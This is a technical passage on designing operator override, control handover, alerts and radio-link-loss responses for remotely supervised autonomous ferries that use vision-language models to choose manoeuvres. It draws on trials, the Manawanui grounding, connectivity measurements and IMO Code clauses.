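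The joystick itself may need overriding. The override requirement covers remote navigation systems as well as autonomous ones, and a joystick jammed at full ahead would keep control indefinitely under either the published rule or a latch. The stop button's signal should therefore bypass the joystick's electronics and take priority over the joystick.

"Simple" means one action, with no menu, mode selection or login at the moment of use. The vessel still has to reject commands from unauthorised people, since IMO expects data to come from authenticated sources. The operator should prove their identity at the start of the watch, and the console should keep that authorisation current in the background.

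### Cancelling a manoeuvre and stopping without steering

An operator who is already watching can cancel the manoeuvre during the 30 seconds the VLM takes, before the vessel moves. A seven-second model leaves much less time, and an operator who is busy elsewhere will probably miss the chance to cancel. A designer could add a short countdown after the choice, but every second of it delays a manoeuvre that may be urgent. Five seconds seems reasonable for a ferry already stationary in open water, but there should be no countdown beside a burning boat.

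A cancellation must still apply when the model's answer arrives after it. Suppose the operator cancels after 20 seconds and the answer arrives after 30. Unless the software links each answer to a particular alert, it may carry out a manoeuvre that the operator has already rejected.

Repeated alerts cause a similar problem. Christensen and colleagues' automatic monitor can check a new image every second or two, and their selector makes one choice each time an alert begins. If a diver's flag disappears from one image and reappears in the next, it could trigger a new alert and a new manoeuvre. An operator could end up cancelling the same manoeuvre repeatedly, much as the Lion Air crew did. After a cancellation, the software should keep warning about that hazard but not start another manoeuvre for it without the operator's permission.

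The stop button proposed earlier holds position without giving the operator the helm. However, it depends on the navigation computer, which may be the part that has failed. The bypass controller can therefore command the computer to hold position and check that it does. If it doesn't, the controller can cut thrust to zero. The vessel will then drift, so the operator has to take the helm soon afterwards.

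### A specification for the override

The figures below are suggested starting points for a small harbour ferry. A builder should replace them with values from the ferry's own trials.

1. Limit the software's force. Cap it at 25% of full force when it follows a path and at 45% when it holds position, which can take more force in wind. Enforce both limits in the bypass controller, so that a fault in the navigation software can't exceed them.

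2. Give every alert a number, and let the operator cancel its manoeuvre from the moment the alert sounds. Show what the vessel will do if the operator cancels. That is normally to hold position, or to follow the approved alternative where holding position is unsafe.

3. After a cancellation, discard any answer that carries the same alert number. Keep warning about the hazard, but do not start another manoeuvre for it until the operator allows one.

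4. Put a stop button at every place from which a person can steer the ferry, with wiring separate from the joystick's. One press ends the manoeuvre and orders the ferry to hold position. If the bypass controller detects no attempt to do so within one second, it disconnects the navigation computer and sets thrust to zero.

5. Let the operator take the helm by moving the joystick more than 10% from the centre for a fifth of a second, which filters out most knocks. Provide a "take helm" button as well, so that an operator can take control with the stick centred and no thrust.

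6. Remove the software's command completely within one second of the operator's action, including the delay on the radio link. Build up the operator's command from half to full weight over the next two seconds. Treat a link too slow to meet the one-second limit as outside the OE.

7. Keep the operator in control when the stick returns to the centre. No timer should restore the voyage plan or an old manoeuvre.

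8. Send a heartbeat from the console ten times a second. If the ferry receives none for one second, it should discard the last joystick command and begin its approved response to a lost link.

9. If the heartbeat continues but the operator touches nothing for 30 seconds, sound an alarm at the console. After another 30 seconds without a reply, alert a second operator and hold position where that is safe. Any movement of the stick should end this and restore the operator's control.

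10. Return control to the software only after the operator has asked for it and confirmed. Delete the old path first, reset the software's target to the ferry's present position and show the operator what the software will do next.

11. Fix the order of priority: the stop button outranks the joystick, and the joystick outranks the software. A lock set by someone working on the ferry's machinery should outrank all three, because a remote command could otherwise start a thruster beside that person's hands.

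12. Record the software's command, the operator's command, the force actually ordered and the name of whoever has control, ten times a second. An investigator can then distinguish an operator who reacted late from a ferry that responded late.

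## Showing the operator what is happening and handing over control

An override is useful only to someone who knows the software is steering, and several operators in the milliAmpere1 trial were unsure whether it was. The operator's screens must show within a few seconds whether the software is steering, then provide enough information to steer by.

### Three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness is the human-factors term for knowing what is happening around you and what is about to happen. In a 1995 paper, the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels:

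- Perceiving: the operator notices a small blue-and-white flag on a buoy to the right.
- Understanding: the operator knows that a diver may be under the water nearby.
- Projecting: the operator can tell that, on its present path, the ferry will pass five metres from the buoy in 20 seconds.

An operator can miss the flag, see it but not know what it means, or understand it but misjudge where the ferry is heading.

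IMO's Code defines situational awareness in the same three steps, but adds the state of the ship's own systems. This matters in a handover because an operator can fully understand the situation on the water and still be wrong about who or what is steering.

### The steps of a handover

The table sets out one workable sequence for the harbour ferry. The wording on the screens is invented.

| Step | What the screen shows or the operator does | Level |
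|---|---|---|
| Alert | A sound, the ferry's name, the time of detection and the time left to act | Perceiving |
| Who is in control | A banner across the camera view: "SOFTWARE IS STEERING" | Understanding |
| What the software saw | An outline around the buoy in the camera view | Perceiving |
| What it means | A label beside the outline: "Diver's flag, 30 m" | Understanding |
| What the ferry is doing and will do next | The path drawn on the water, with the speed and the place where the ferry will stop | Projecting |
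| Acceptance | The operator presses "I am watching this ferry", and the other consoles show the operator's name | Understanding |
| Control | The operator pushes the joystick or presses "Take helm" | None (an action) |
| Confirmation | The banner changes to "YOU ARE STEERING" | Understanding |
| Return to autonomous operation | The route the software will follow, shown before the operator confirms | Projecting |

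This order suits an operator who has time. The override must always work without it, because an operator who sees a swimmer in front of the bow should be able to push the joystick before touching anything else. The console can record the acceptance afterwards.

A button marked "Accept" would be a bad choice because pressing it could mean that the operator has heard the alert, has taken responsibility for the ferry or approves of the manoeuvre. An operator who thinks it means approval may also believe that the ferry won't start the manoeuvre until somebody presses it.

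The console should change the banner only when the ferry confirms that the software's command has dropped to zero. If it changed the banner as soon as the joystick moved, it would show the operator's request as already carried out.

IMO wants no more than one alert, where practicable, for each situation that needs attention. A single diver's flag could easily set off three alerts: one from the monitor that detects unusual scenes, one for a function leaving its ODD and one for the start of the manoeuvre. The software should merge them into one alert and update it. Only the station of the operator in charge should be able to acknowledge or silence the alert, though other stations can display it. The master should receive alerts at all times.

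Giving control back to the software is also hazardous, because software that could not recognise the diver's flag before the handover still can't afterwards. The operator must therefore be able to draw a keep-out area on the map, which the software then treats as land. If the area blocks the planned route, the master has to approve the change. Christensen and colleagues also recommend that markers stay on the map after the vessel has left the area, which would help on the ferry's next crossing.

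### What five operators found difficult

Before the trial on the milliAmpere1, each participant practised moving the vessel forward and to the left and turning it 180 degrees. Christensen and colleagues did not tell them that the hazard would be a diver's flag. During the run the participants thought aloud, and afterwards they answered questions with the screens still in front of them. The researchers then sorted the participants' comments by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

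At the level of perception, participants were unsure when the software had first detected the hazard and what had happened since. The map marked the detection point and showed the time since detection, but people under time pressure overlooked both. The alert banner and the model's text were on an upper screen and the map was on a lower one, so people watching the camera view tended to miss details on the map, and people using the map paid less attention to the water.

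Several participants did not know what the software was trying to achieve, or when it was trying to steer away from the flag. They were using a workstation that Gusev and colleagues (2025) had designed around the camera view, with explicit cues about who is in control. The trial added its own windows, which may have competed with those cues. An assessor should therefore ask operators who is steering, as well as checking that an indicator exists.

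To help them project what would happen next, participants wanted the vessel's path and a recommended corridor drawn in the camera view. The software did not keep tracking the hazard, and they wanted it to, so that the hazard would not disappear from one image to the next.

Participants found the model's text too long, and some ignored it altogether. In the one run the researchers describe in detail, the text was about 48 words long. Reading that takes 12 seconds at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, which is more than half of the 20 seconds suggested earlier for an attentive operator with a simple problem. An eight-word message, "Diver's flag, right. Passing left at 1 knot", would contain most of what an operator needs. The researchers did not test a shorter version, so they can't say how much it would help.

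Outlining the hazard in the camera view requires a separate component, because the selector's output does not include the hazard's position. This component must locate the hazard, such as a buoy, in the image and track it as the vessel pitches and turns. An outline around the wrong buoy would be worse than none, so the software should remove the outline when it loses track of the hazard and show where and when it last detected the object.

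A trial with five operators is enough to reveal a common problem. If half of all operators would misread who is in control, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will do so. But a mistake that one operator in ten makes would not appear in 59% of such trials. Even if all five dock safely, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

The design also limits the findings, because the researchers chose the participants internally and used a single scenario. They told the participants beforehand that they would need to take control and bring the vessel to the nearest dock, so the trial provides little evidence of whether operators would decide correctly when to step in. All five participants thought the system was more useful than no guidance, but none did the task without the system for comparison.

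### Whether explaining the software's reasoning helps

Researchers call a design transparent when it lets people see what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Explainable AI for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, reviewed 100 studies of transparency and concluded that opaque decisions and poorly calibrated interaction between people and automation are still major barriers to safe adoption.

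Van de Merwe (2023) divides what a collision-avoidance system can show into four layers: the objects it has detected, its assessment of the risk, the actions it plans and how it is carrying them out. The first three correspond roughly to Endsley's levels. The fourth shows whether the ship is doing what the software or the operator ordered, and designers can easily forget it because it gives the operator no new information while everything works.

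An earlier review by van de Merwe and two co-authors found that transparency had a "promising effect" on performance without adding mental workload. That result applies to people who respond to the software's proposals and people who supervise it. Taking over a moving ferry is a different task with a time limit, so the benefit may not extend to it. The review supports explanations most clearly for an operator who has time to use them, such as one whose ferry has already slowed to 1 knot.

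Reading a display also takes time, as well as adding to workload. Twelve seconds of reading may not feel demanding, but the ferry travels six metres at 1 knot in that time. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes an experiment that measured situation awareness, mental workload and task performance in 34 nautical navigators as they interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. A company choosing between displays should use all three measures too, because operators may understand a scene better with one display but act later.

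Designers can reduce the burden on the operator by dividing the explanation into parts. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* describes separate layers built from labels, diagrams and simulations, and reports simulator trials with nautical students and licensed navigators. During a handover, the label and the path should appear immediately, and the operator can open the rest when there is time. Testing a display with both groups is sensible because a label that a novice needs may distract an experienced navigator.

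A confidence figure may not help the operator, even though it seems the simplest explanation to provide. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) tested one in a simple simulated collision-avoidance task, using a decision aid that was highly reliable but sometimes wrong. People tend to follow such aids too much or too little, so the researchers sometimes showed a confidence figure that reflected how difficult the case really was. The paper's title presents the attempt as a failure. The VLM's confidence is an even weaker signal, because the model generates the number itself and nobody has shown that it tracks the model's errors on diver's flags. Until a company has tested that, it should log the number and keep it off the operator's screen.

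### Sensible advice about a hazard the model missed

An explanation can also be plausible but wrong. On the ten scenes with a diver's flag, some of the models Christensen and colleagues tested scored much higher for advice than for identifying the flag.

| Model and reasoning setting | Identified the flag (0 to 1) | Explained the danger (0 to 1) | Gave sound advice (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, high | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
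| GPT-5 mini, medium | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 nano hardly ever recognised the flag, but its advice averaged 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means safe but vague. The scores are rough because the grader was another language model that read the answers without seeing the pictures. Models that missed a hazard sometimes recommended slowing down or keeping clear, which is reasonable in almost any scene at sea. Any model that writes fluently could miss a hazard and still give advice that sounds sensible.

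The words "keep clear" can cause harm once the operator has to decide what to keep clear of. An operator who assumes the software has identified the danger may avoid the buoy but still pass far too close to a diver.

Experience with the system can make this worse. The lowest-scoring quarter of all answers included 64% of the answers about diver's flags and only 1% of those about fires. An operator who has read twenty accurate explanations of fires has good reason to trust the next one, but those explanations give hardly any reason to trust one about a diver's flag.

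The written advice can also be right when the chosen path is wrong. GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting scored 0.86 for its written advice over all 40 scenes, but people accepted its choice of path in only 68% of them. The software doesn't check that the advice and the path agree. If the advice is to pass to the left of the buoy but the chosen path goes to the right, the vessel follows the path.

To help the operator notice such errors, the display should show the image the model received, with its timestamp, beside the live view, and enlarge the object the model named. If the label reads "buoy" and the enlarged picture shows a flag, an operator who knows the flag can spot the mistake in a second or two. If the object covers only a few pixels, enlarging it won't help, and the label should read "Too small to identify".

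Advice should not appear without a named cause. The designer can give the software a list of hazards it may name and have it show "UNIDENTIFIED HAZARD" for anything else, with the general advice hidden until the operator presses a key. This makes the operator look at the water instead of reading something reassuring. It doesn't help when the model confidently names the wrong hazard from the list, so the operator still needs the enlarged picture.

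A second warning sign is when the monitor flags a scene as unusual but the VLM describes something ordinary, such as a buoy. One of them is wrong, so the display should show the disagreement and leave the alert open. Most of these cases will be false alarms, which operators will be tempted to dismiss, so this check is unlikely to help much unless the designer can reduce them.

Finally, drawing the chosen path over the live view lets the operator compare it with the accompanying text. The path is probably the most valuable item on the screen, because it shows what the ferry is about to do even if the model's interpretation of the scene is wrong.

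### How the crew of HMNZS Manawanui misread their ship

The grounding of the New Zealand navy's survey ship shows how quickly a wrong belief about control can form. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui* reconstructs the events from the bridge recorder. The ship's main thrusters propelled it and could swivel to steer it, and in autopilot the software set their direction.

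| Time on 5 October 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes into autopilot, heading towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | The bridge orders a turn to starboard, but the thrusters don't follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm starts on the electronic chart, and nobody comments on it |
| 18:15:57 | The officer steering reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The bridge orders the thrusters astern at 80% power, but their actual angle differs from the order |
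| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100% with both thrusters still pushing ahead |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:18:23 | The officer reports having shut down the engines |
| 18:19:58 | The crew try the backup controls and get no response |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot |
| 18:28:00 | The thrusters respond to orders again |

The Court heard competing evidence about the cause, but its conclusion is well supported. It found no evidence of power loss or of steering or control failure, and the thrusters responded again within about 20 seconds of the crew switching off the autopilot. Moments after control returned, the recorder picked up someone on the bridge saying "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

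The ship responded to some of the crew's orders, which probably made the mistake harder to spot. Judging by the record, the thrusters probably responded to the orders for more power but not to the orders to change direction. The officer thought the ship was going full astern, but it sped up towards the reef from about 6 knots. The shutdown then cut all thrust. When the crew tried the main thrusters and the backup controls a minute and a half later, the lack of response must have looked like proof that the machinery had failed.

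The crew had 3 minutes and 12 seconds between the first order the ship didn't respond to and the impact. Taking the ship out of autopilot would have worked whichever explanation was true. It was also the correct first step for a thruster failure, but the crew did not take it. A remote operations centre should adopt a similar rule that if a ship doesn't respond, the operator presses "Take helm" before looking for the fault.

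The console should warn operators when an order has no effect, because people who believe they are steering have no reason to check a mode indicator in a corner of the screen. On the ferry specified earlier, pushing the joystick takes control from the autopilot. The push can still have no effect if another station has control, if someone working on the machinery has locked the joystick or if the link is down. In each case, the console should respond to the push with a large message giving the reason, such as "NO EFFECT: THE BACKUP CONSOLE IS STEERING". It should also show the ordered and actual thrust side by side, and sound an alarm if they differ for more than a second or two.

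Better displays would not have made up for the crew's gaps in training. The Court found that the officer steering had not completed the courses required for a qualification on that ship, and that the supervisor had no such qualification. When the New Zealand Defence Force published the findings, the navy's chief added that its ships have so little in common that people must learn new procedures each time they change ships. A remote operator may change ships several times an hour, so the banner, the colours and the "Take helm" button should be identical for every ship a centre operates.

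### Moving control from one station to another

A handover can also take place between two people, for example at the end of a watch or when a second centre takes over a ship. IMO's two rules for such transfers are that only one place has control at a time and that there is no gap in control. These are hard to meet together because nobody is steering if the first station releases control before the second takes it, and both are steering if the first releases it too late.

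The ferry itself can resolve this by keeping a single record of which station it obeys. Suppose that Ana at the main console is handing over to Ben at the backup console:

1. Ana offers the ferry to Ben, or Ben asks for it. Both consoles show the request, and Ana is still steering.
2. Ben's console exchanges test messages with the ferry, to prove that the link works before anyone depends on it. The ferry refuses any centre that is not on its approved list.
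3. Ana tells Ben where the ferry is, what the hazard is and what she was about to do. Ben repeats the hazard back to her.
4. Ben sets his joystick to match Ana's, or Ana puts the ferry into station-keeping first. Otherwise the thrust could jump at the moment of transfer.
5. Ben accepts. In a single step, the ferry replaces Ana's name with Ben's in its record and issues a new transfer number. From then on it ignores any steering command that carries the old number, including one that was delayed on the way.
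6. The ferry reports the change to both consoles and to a display on board.
7. Ben makes a small movement and sees the ferry respond. Only then does Ana leave her seat.

The transfer number prevents the ferry from obeying two people, but it can't guarantee that both consoles are up to date. Computer scientists have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make two parties certain that they agree, so the designer has to choose which mistake the screens may make. A console should show "YOU ARE STEERING" only while it keeps receiving confirmation from the ferry, and otherwise "CONTROL NOT CONFIRMED". In the worst case, Ana and Ben are both briefly unsure whether they have control, which is safer than both being sure that they do.

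If Ben's acceptance is lost, Ana keeps control of the ferry. If Ben's console loses power just after the ferry has switched to it, the console's heartbeat signal stops and the ferry begins its approved response to a lost link. Control should not return to Ana automatically, because she may already have stood up. Her console should instead sound an alarm and let her take control back with one press.

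During a transfer, the stop button should work at both consoles, because either person may be the first to see a swimmer. Stopping the ferry is different from steering it, but an assessor could object that two working stop buttons put control in two places. The company should therefore agree on the distinction with the flag state in advance and write it into the procedure.

People don't always follow a procedure like this in an emergency. After the Manawanui grounded, the captain told another officer to take over the thruster controls. That officer did so without formally taking charge of the ship from the officer he replaced, and the Court did not criticise him. On a remotely supervised ship, the log should therefore record separately who is at the controls and who is responsible for the ship. If they are different people, a question should appear on the screen without blocking the person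 steering.

Some transfers have to happen without the first operator's agreement, for example if Ana has fainted or an intruder is using her console. IMO expects a separate means of cutting off communications and control from a centre whose security has failed. The ship should then enter a fallback state or, if possible, be controlled from another location, which may be on board. A forced transfer should require a second authorised person, sound an alarm at both stations and record who ordered it. Finding the second person adds a few seconds, so the stop button has to keep working in the meantime.

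## Planning for loss of the link

The joystick, the stop button and every transfer between stations depend on messages reaching the ship. When the radio link fails, human authority is limited to what the master approved in advance and what someone on board or in a nearby boat can do. The designer has to decide before departure how the ship will detect the failure, what it will do next and how people ashore will regain control.

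### Delays and outages measured on ships

Ordinary delay hardly matters to a slow ferry. *FjordLink* (Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel, 2025) reports four months of connection measurements from a research vessel in Germany's Kiel Fjord, comparing two public 5G networks with Starlink, a low-orbit satellite internet service. The table shows how long a message took to reach land and return.

| Network | Median, moving | Slowest 1%, moving | Slowest 1%, in port |
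|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 46 ms | Over 82 ms | Over 107 ms |
| 5G, first operator | 41 ms | Over 1,376 ms | Over 118 ms |
| 5G, second operator | 38 ms | Over 450 ms | Over 185 ms |

A ferry at 6 knots moves about 14 centimetres in 46 milliseconds. The slow messages are the problem, because a 1.4-second delay alone could exceed the one-second limit suggested earlier for removing the software's command.

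These figures also understate the delay the operator experiences, because the camera and screen add their own. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), video from a road vehicle took an average of 202 milliseconds to get from the scene to the operator's screen.

Most Starlink outages recorded on two cruise ships lasted about a second or less. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports 44 outages in 83.5 hours on one ship and 364 in 131.7 hours on the other. Obstructions caused 84 outages on the second ship, mostly while it lay beside a bridge in Dubrovnik. One interruption there lasted about six seconds, until Starlink's next scheduled change of satellite, which happens every 15 seconds.

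Long outages do happen. In August 2025, a global Starlink failure cut off two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels near California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link (2026). Extra Starlink terminals on each vessel would not have helped. The company advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*. That allows up to 8.8 hours without service a year, and designers have to plan for both 31,500 one-second gaps and nearly nine one-hour gaps.

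Satellite and 5G links complement each other well. The 5G networks in Kiel were much less reliable on the move than in port, whereas Starlink did slightly worse in port. A harbour ferry with one of each is better protected than a ferry with two of the same kind, provided that the two links don't share equipment on board or ashore.

Capacity is less certain. On the moving vessel in Kiel, uploads over the 5G networks averaged 41 and 49 megabits a second, which Denizer and colleagues consider enough for several cameras. But *Considerations on data capacity in 5G networks for MASS vessel communication* (2025) concludes that public 5G lacks the upload capacity for remote control of ships outside the usual coverage areas. Both can be true, since Kiel Fjord is close to a city. Capacity also depends on how many vessels share the link. Futurism cites a Navy report that found limits to Starlink "under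 multiple-vehicle load". A successful trial with one ferry therefore doesn't show that the link can carry video from ten at once.

### How the ship detects a failing link

The console's heartbeat, sent ten times a second, shows only that messages are reaching the ferry from shore. The path back may have failed, leaving the operator looking at a frozen picture of an empty harbour. Each heartbeat should therefore include the number and time of the last message the console received from the ferry. The ferry can then measure the round trip, count missing messages and detect a failure in either direction. The console should also show the age of the video and black it out once the latest frame is more than a second old.

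A late steering command can be worse than a lost one, because the ferry carries it out in a situation that has changed. *Data-Driven Adaptive Resource Allocation for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (2026), which tested remote driving over rural 5G, treats any message that takes longer than 800 milliseconds as lost. A ferry could start with the same limit for joystick commands, but it should still obey a late stop command from the station in control, because an operator who wanted to stop a second ago almost certainly still does.

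Video needs far more bandwidth than commands, so it will often fail first. The operator can then stop the ferry but can't see well enough to steer it. The console should warn against steering and offer commands that don't require a picture, such as holding position or going to a waiting area. It shouldn't lock the joystick, because the operator may have information from another source, such as a phone call from someone on the dock.

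### Setting the timeout

The timeout is how long the ferry waits without a valid heartbeat before it treats the link as lost. If the timeout is too short, passing under a bridge can cause an emergency stop. On the cruise ship with more outages, one terminal or another lost its connection 2.8 times an hour on average. If one outage in ten outlasted a one-second timeout, a ferry with the same outage rate and no second link would stop needlessly about every 3.6 hours. These stops would annoy passengers and could surprise a ship coming up behind, and operators could learn to ignore the alarm.

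If the timeout is too long, the ferry travels a long way while nobody can intervene. The table shows the distances for the light ferry used earlier, which moves at 6 knots and needs 48 metres to stop.

| Timeout | Distance before the ferry reacts | Distance before it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 m | 51 m |
| 5 seconds | 15 m | 63 m |
| 10 seconds | 31 m | 79 m |
| 30 seconds | 93 m | 140 m |

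The designer can work backwards from the distance the master is willing to let the ferry travel without supervision:

timeout ≤ (L − v² / (2a)) / v

L is that distance, v is the speed and a is the speed lost per second of braking. If the master allows 100 metres, the light ferry's timeout can be at most 17 seconds, just long enough to wait for Starlink's next change of satellite. A ferry with a second link can use a 10-second timeout, because the other network should cover most shorter gaps. The heavier ship needs 238 metres to stop from 6 knots, so no timeout meets the 100-metre limit. It has to go more slowly, or the master has to accept a longer distance.

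A different limit applies while an operator is steering. Under the specification above, the system discards the joystick command after one second so that the ferry doesn't keep turning on an old instruction. The approved response can then start mildly, by levelling off the thrust and trying the second link, and move to a full stop only after ten seconds.

### What IMO expects of the link and the centre

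The timeout belongs in the operational envelope (OE), which IMO wants to cover connectivity. The designer can write there that the ferry operates normally through gaps in the link of up to ten seconds. A gap within that limit is then a degraded state at most, and a longer one calls for a fallback state.

Under Chapter 17 of the Code, which covers connectivity, the company should set requirements for each phase of the voyage and each mode of operation (17.2.8). This makes sense because docking by joystick needs good video, which an open crossing may not. The company should then monitor the link against those requirements and have measures ready for poor performance as well as for disconnection (17.2.9). The record attached to the remote operations centre's certificate lists the link performance that the flag state accepted, so an assessor can compare it with last month's logs.

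Under clause 24.2.5, machinery should support the fallback states and tolerate a link that is lost or too weak. This rules out some easily overlooked dependencies, such as a battery controller that waits for a server ashore or a software licence that needs renewing online. An assessor can find such dependencies by disconnecting every antenna for two hours while the ferry, with a safety crew on board, goes through its fallback states.

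The centre can fail while the radio still works. Neither its failure nor its recovery should put the ship in an unsafe state (18.2.2). Designers are likely to forget about recovery. A console that restarts with its joystick jammed to one side could send the ferry a command to turn hard as its first message. Clause 18.2.5 also requires another station to be able to take over safely during such a failure, so the backup centre can't depend on the first centre's power, network or login server.

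A compromised centre is harder to deal with, because an intruder's console can keep sending regular heartbeats so that no timeout expires. Clause 12.4.3 therefore calls for early detection of a breach, as well as the separate means of cutting the centre off. Attackers may target that cut-off too, so it should be able to remove a centre's authority but never to steer. An attacker who triggers it can then only stop the ferry. The ship should restore contact only after someone has secured the centre and confirmed that it is safe. If a security incident cuts communications, clause 12.6 requires the ship to be able to stay in its fallback state until secure contact returns. IMO gives no time limit, and investigating a breach could take days.

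The clauses on compromised centres apply to every ship under the Code, but flag states can waive chapters 17, 18 and 24.

### Choosing a response

No single response suits a whole crossing.

| Response | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Thrusters, a position fix and enough energy | In a fairway, in strong current or once the batteries run low |
| Slow down | Enough speed left to steer | When a ship is close behind, or when the outage lasts longer than the extra time gained |
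| Continue the approved route | Working sensors and collision avoidance | When the hazard is one the software can't recognise |
| Anchor | Suitable depth and seabed, and an anchor that works without a crew | Over cables, near divers or in deep water |
| Go to a waiting area | A charted area with room, and a safe way there | When it is far away, or when other ships are heading for it too |
| Switch to a second centre | A ready operator and a separate network | When the ship's own radio has failed |
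| Hand over to people on board or nearby | A qualified person and local controls | When the nearest person is half an hour away |

Continuing the route is sometimes the safest choice after the link is lost. A ferry halfway across a fairway should clear the fairway before it stops, and one 20 metres from an empty dock should probably finish docking. Crews on other vessels may not know that the ferry has lost its link, and the Code gives an autonomous ship no privilege over a conventional one.

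Holding position is a good first response in open water, but it is poorly suited to a whole night because the thrusters use energy continuously, whereas an anchor uses almost none. IMO expects anchoring equipment to work autonomously or remotely during fallback states (23.2.5). However, the software should never drop anchor near a diver's flag, because the anchor could hit the diver.

The master can approve a sequence of actions for loss of the link along with the voyage plan. For the harbour ferry, it might read: "After ten seconds without a link, hold position. In the fairway, first continue along the route at 3 knots until clear. Within 20 metres of an empty dock, finish docking. After ten minutes, go to the waiting area if the way is clear. If the battery falls below 40%, anchor at the nearest approved spot." These stages also put time limits on the master's consent, so approval to continue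 for half a minute does not extend to an hour.

A network-wide outage triggers the same plan on every ferry at once. Ten ferries heading for one small waiting area would create a new collision risk, so each needs its own place there.

An operator who loses the link can still phone the harbour authority, warn nearby boats and send someone out. The console has the approved sequence and the ferry's last confirmed position, so it can show where the ferry should be by now, clearly marked as an estimate.

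### When the link fails in the middle of a takeover

Suppose the link fails just after the operator has pulled the ferry away from path 11 because they saw a diver surface there. The ferry can keep following the operator's last command, stop, or return control to the software.

When the link is lost, keeping the last command works for a moment. Most of the satellite outages on the cruise ships ended within about a second, and dropping the command at once would interrupt a turn that the operator was still making. But the command soon becomes dangerous if the vessel keeps following it, since running full astern may be right for three seconds but may drive the ferry into the dock if it continues for twenty.

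Christensen and colleagues chose to return control to the software when the link is lost. This keeps the vessel from drifting, but if the software then resumes path 11, it overrides the operator's decision and sends the ferry back towards the diver.

The best rule for a small ferry is to keep applying the operator's last command for up to one second, then stop and let the software hold position. The path that the operator interrupted should stay blocked. If holding position is unsafe, the ferry can follow its approved alternative, provided that this also avoids the blocked path. The direction of the operator's last push is weak evidence of where the danger is, because the push may have been part of an unfinished correction.

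If the link fails after the operator has accepted the alert but before they have touched the controls, the ferry can finish the manoeuvre and wait at the far end, because nobody has rejected it. Pressing "I am watching this ferry" shouldn't count as an objection. If it did, a link failure at that moment would stop a ferry moving away from a fire.

### Models in the cloud and models on board

Christensen and colleagues accessed their VLMs over the internet. A ship that does this can lose contact with both its selector and its operator in the same outage, even though each is meant to back up the other.

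Suppose a link is down 0.1% of the time. If the operator and the model share that link, both are out of reach at the same time for 8.8 hours a year, compared with about 32 seconds if they used separate links that failed independently.

A model on board removes this dependency and makes delays more predictable. Christensen and colleagues suggest trying models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, the parameters take up 7 to 30 gigabytes of memory, which a single powerful computer can provide. They mention running such models either on board or at the remote operations centre, but only a model on board helps when the link is down.

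The main objection is that a small model may perform poorly. The smallest GPT-5 model in their tests hardly ever recognised a diver's flag, and they tested no model on board. Newer small models may do much better, but a builder has to show that with pictures from the ferry's own cameras. The onboard computer also drains the batteries that power the thrusters.

Even a good onboard model should have less freedom during an outage, because nobody can correct its choice. The permitted manoeuvres should shrink to those that would be acceptable even if the model had misread the scene. This is frustrating because an unsupervised vessel arguably needs good judgement most, though the model can still use its judgement to add caution. While the link works, the vessel could also query a larger model ashore, but it shouldn't wait for the answer.

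### Regaining control

A returning link should not restore the previous situation automatically. The ferry may have moved, another centre may have taken over and the operator may have left the console. A workable sequence is:

1. The ferry contacts the centre, rather than waiting for a call. The cruise ships' internet addresses changed during their voyages, as Zhao and colleagues found, so a centre that relied on a stored address might not find the ship.
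2. The ferry and the console prove their identities with secret keys and a fresh random number, which prevents an intruder from replaying an old recording. After a security breach, they need new keys.
3. The ferry deletes every command from before or during the outage and issues a new transfer number.
4. The stop button works again at once. The ferry restores the joystick only after 30 seconds of good connection, so that a flickering link doesn't pass control back and forth. In an emergency the operator can skip this wait with one press.
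5. The ferry sends a current picture and a short summary, such as "Link lost 4 minutes. Holding position. Battery 71%." The full log can follow later, when it won't compete with the video.
6. The operator takes over as in any other handover and confirms that the ferry responds.
7. The ferry resumes its voyage only when the operator asks for it.

Until the operator completes step 6, the ferry stays in its fallback state. If the link drops again during the sequence, the ferry continues the approved response from the stage it had reached, so that brief connections can't keep resetting the ten-minute limit on holding position.

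Sometimes the link won't come back, because the radio has burned out or water has reached the antenna cable. The last step of the plan therefore has to be a qualified person travelling to the ferry and using the controls on board. The company should state how long that takes at night and in bad weather, and the ferry's batteries or anchor have to be able to keep it safe for longer than that.

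## Keeping operators ready when they supervise several ships

The time budgets and handover steps above assume that an operator can attend to a ship as soon as it raises an alert. This is realistic if each ship has its own operator, but an operator supervising ten ferries may be docking one by hand when another encounters a diver's flag.

### Why companies want one operator for many ships

Staffing one console day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five people working 35 hours each. Ten ships with an operator each would need 48 people, compared with five if one operator could watch all ten. *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) lists lower costs as one of the aims of supervising ships from land. Keeping one operator per ship can remove people from danger at sea, but it saves little on wages.

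Assigning one operator to each ship is still the cautious starting point. IMO's Code gives the example of a centre whose operators have approval to control one ship. If the company adds a second ship, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind that approval (6.4.2).

The Marit still has two people on board who can take control, so experience with ships like it is weak evidence of how many ships an operator could handle without that help.

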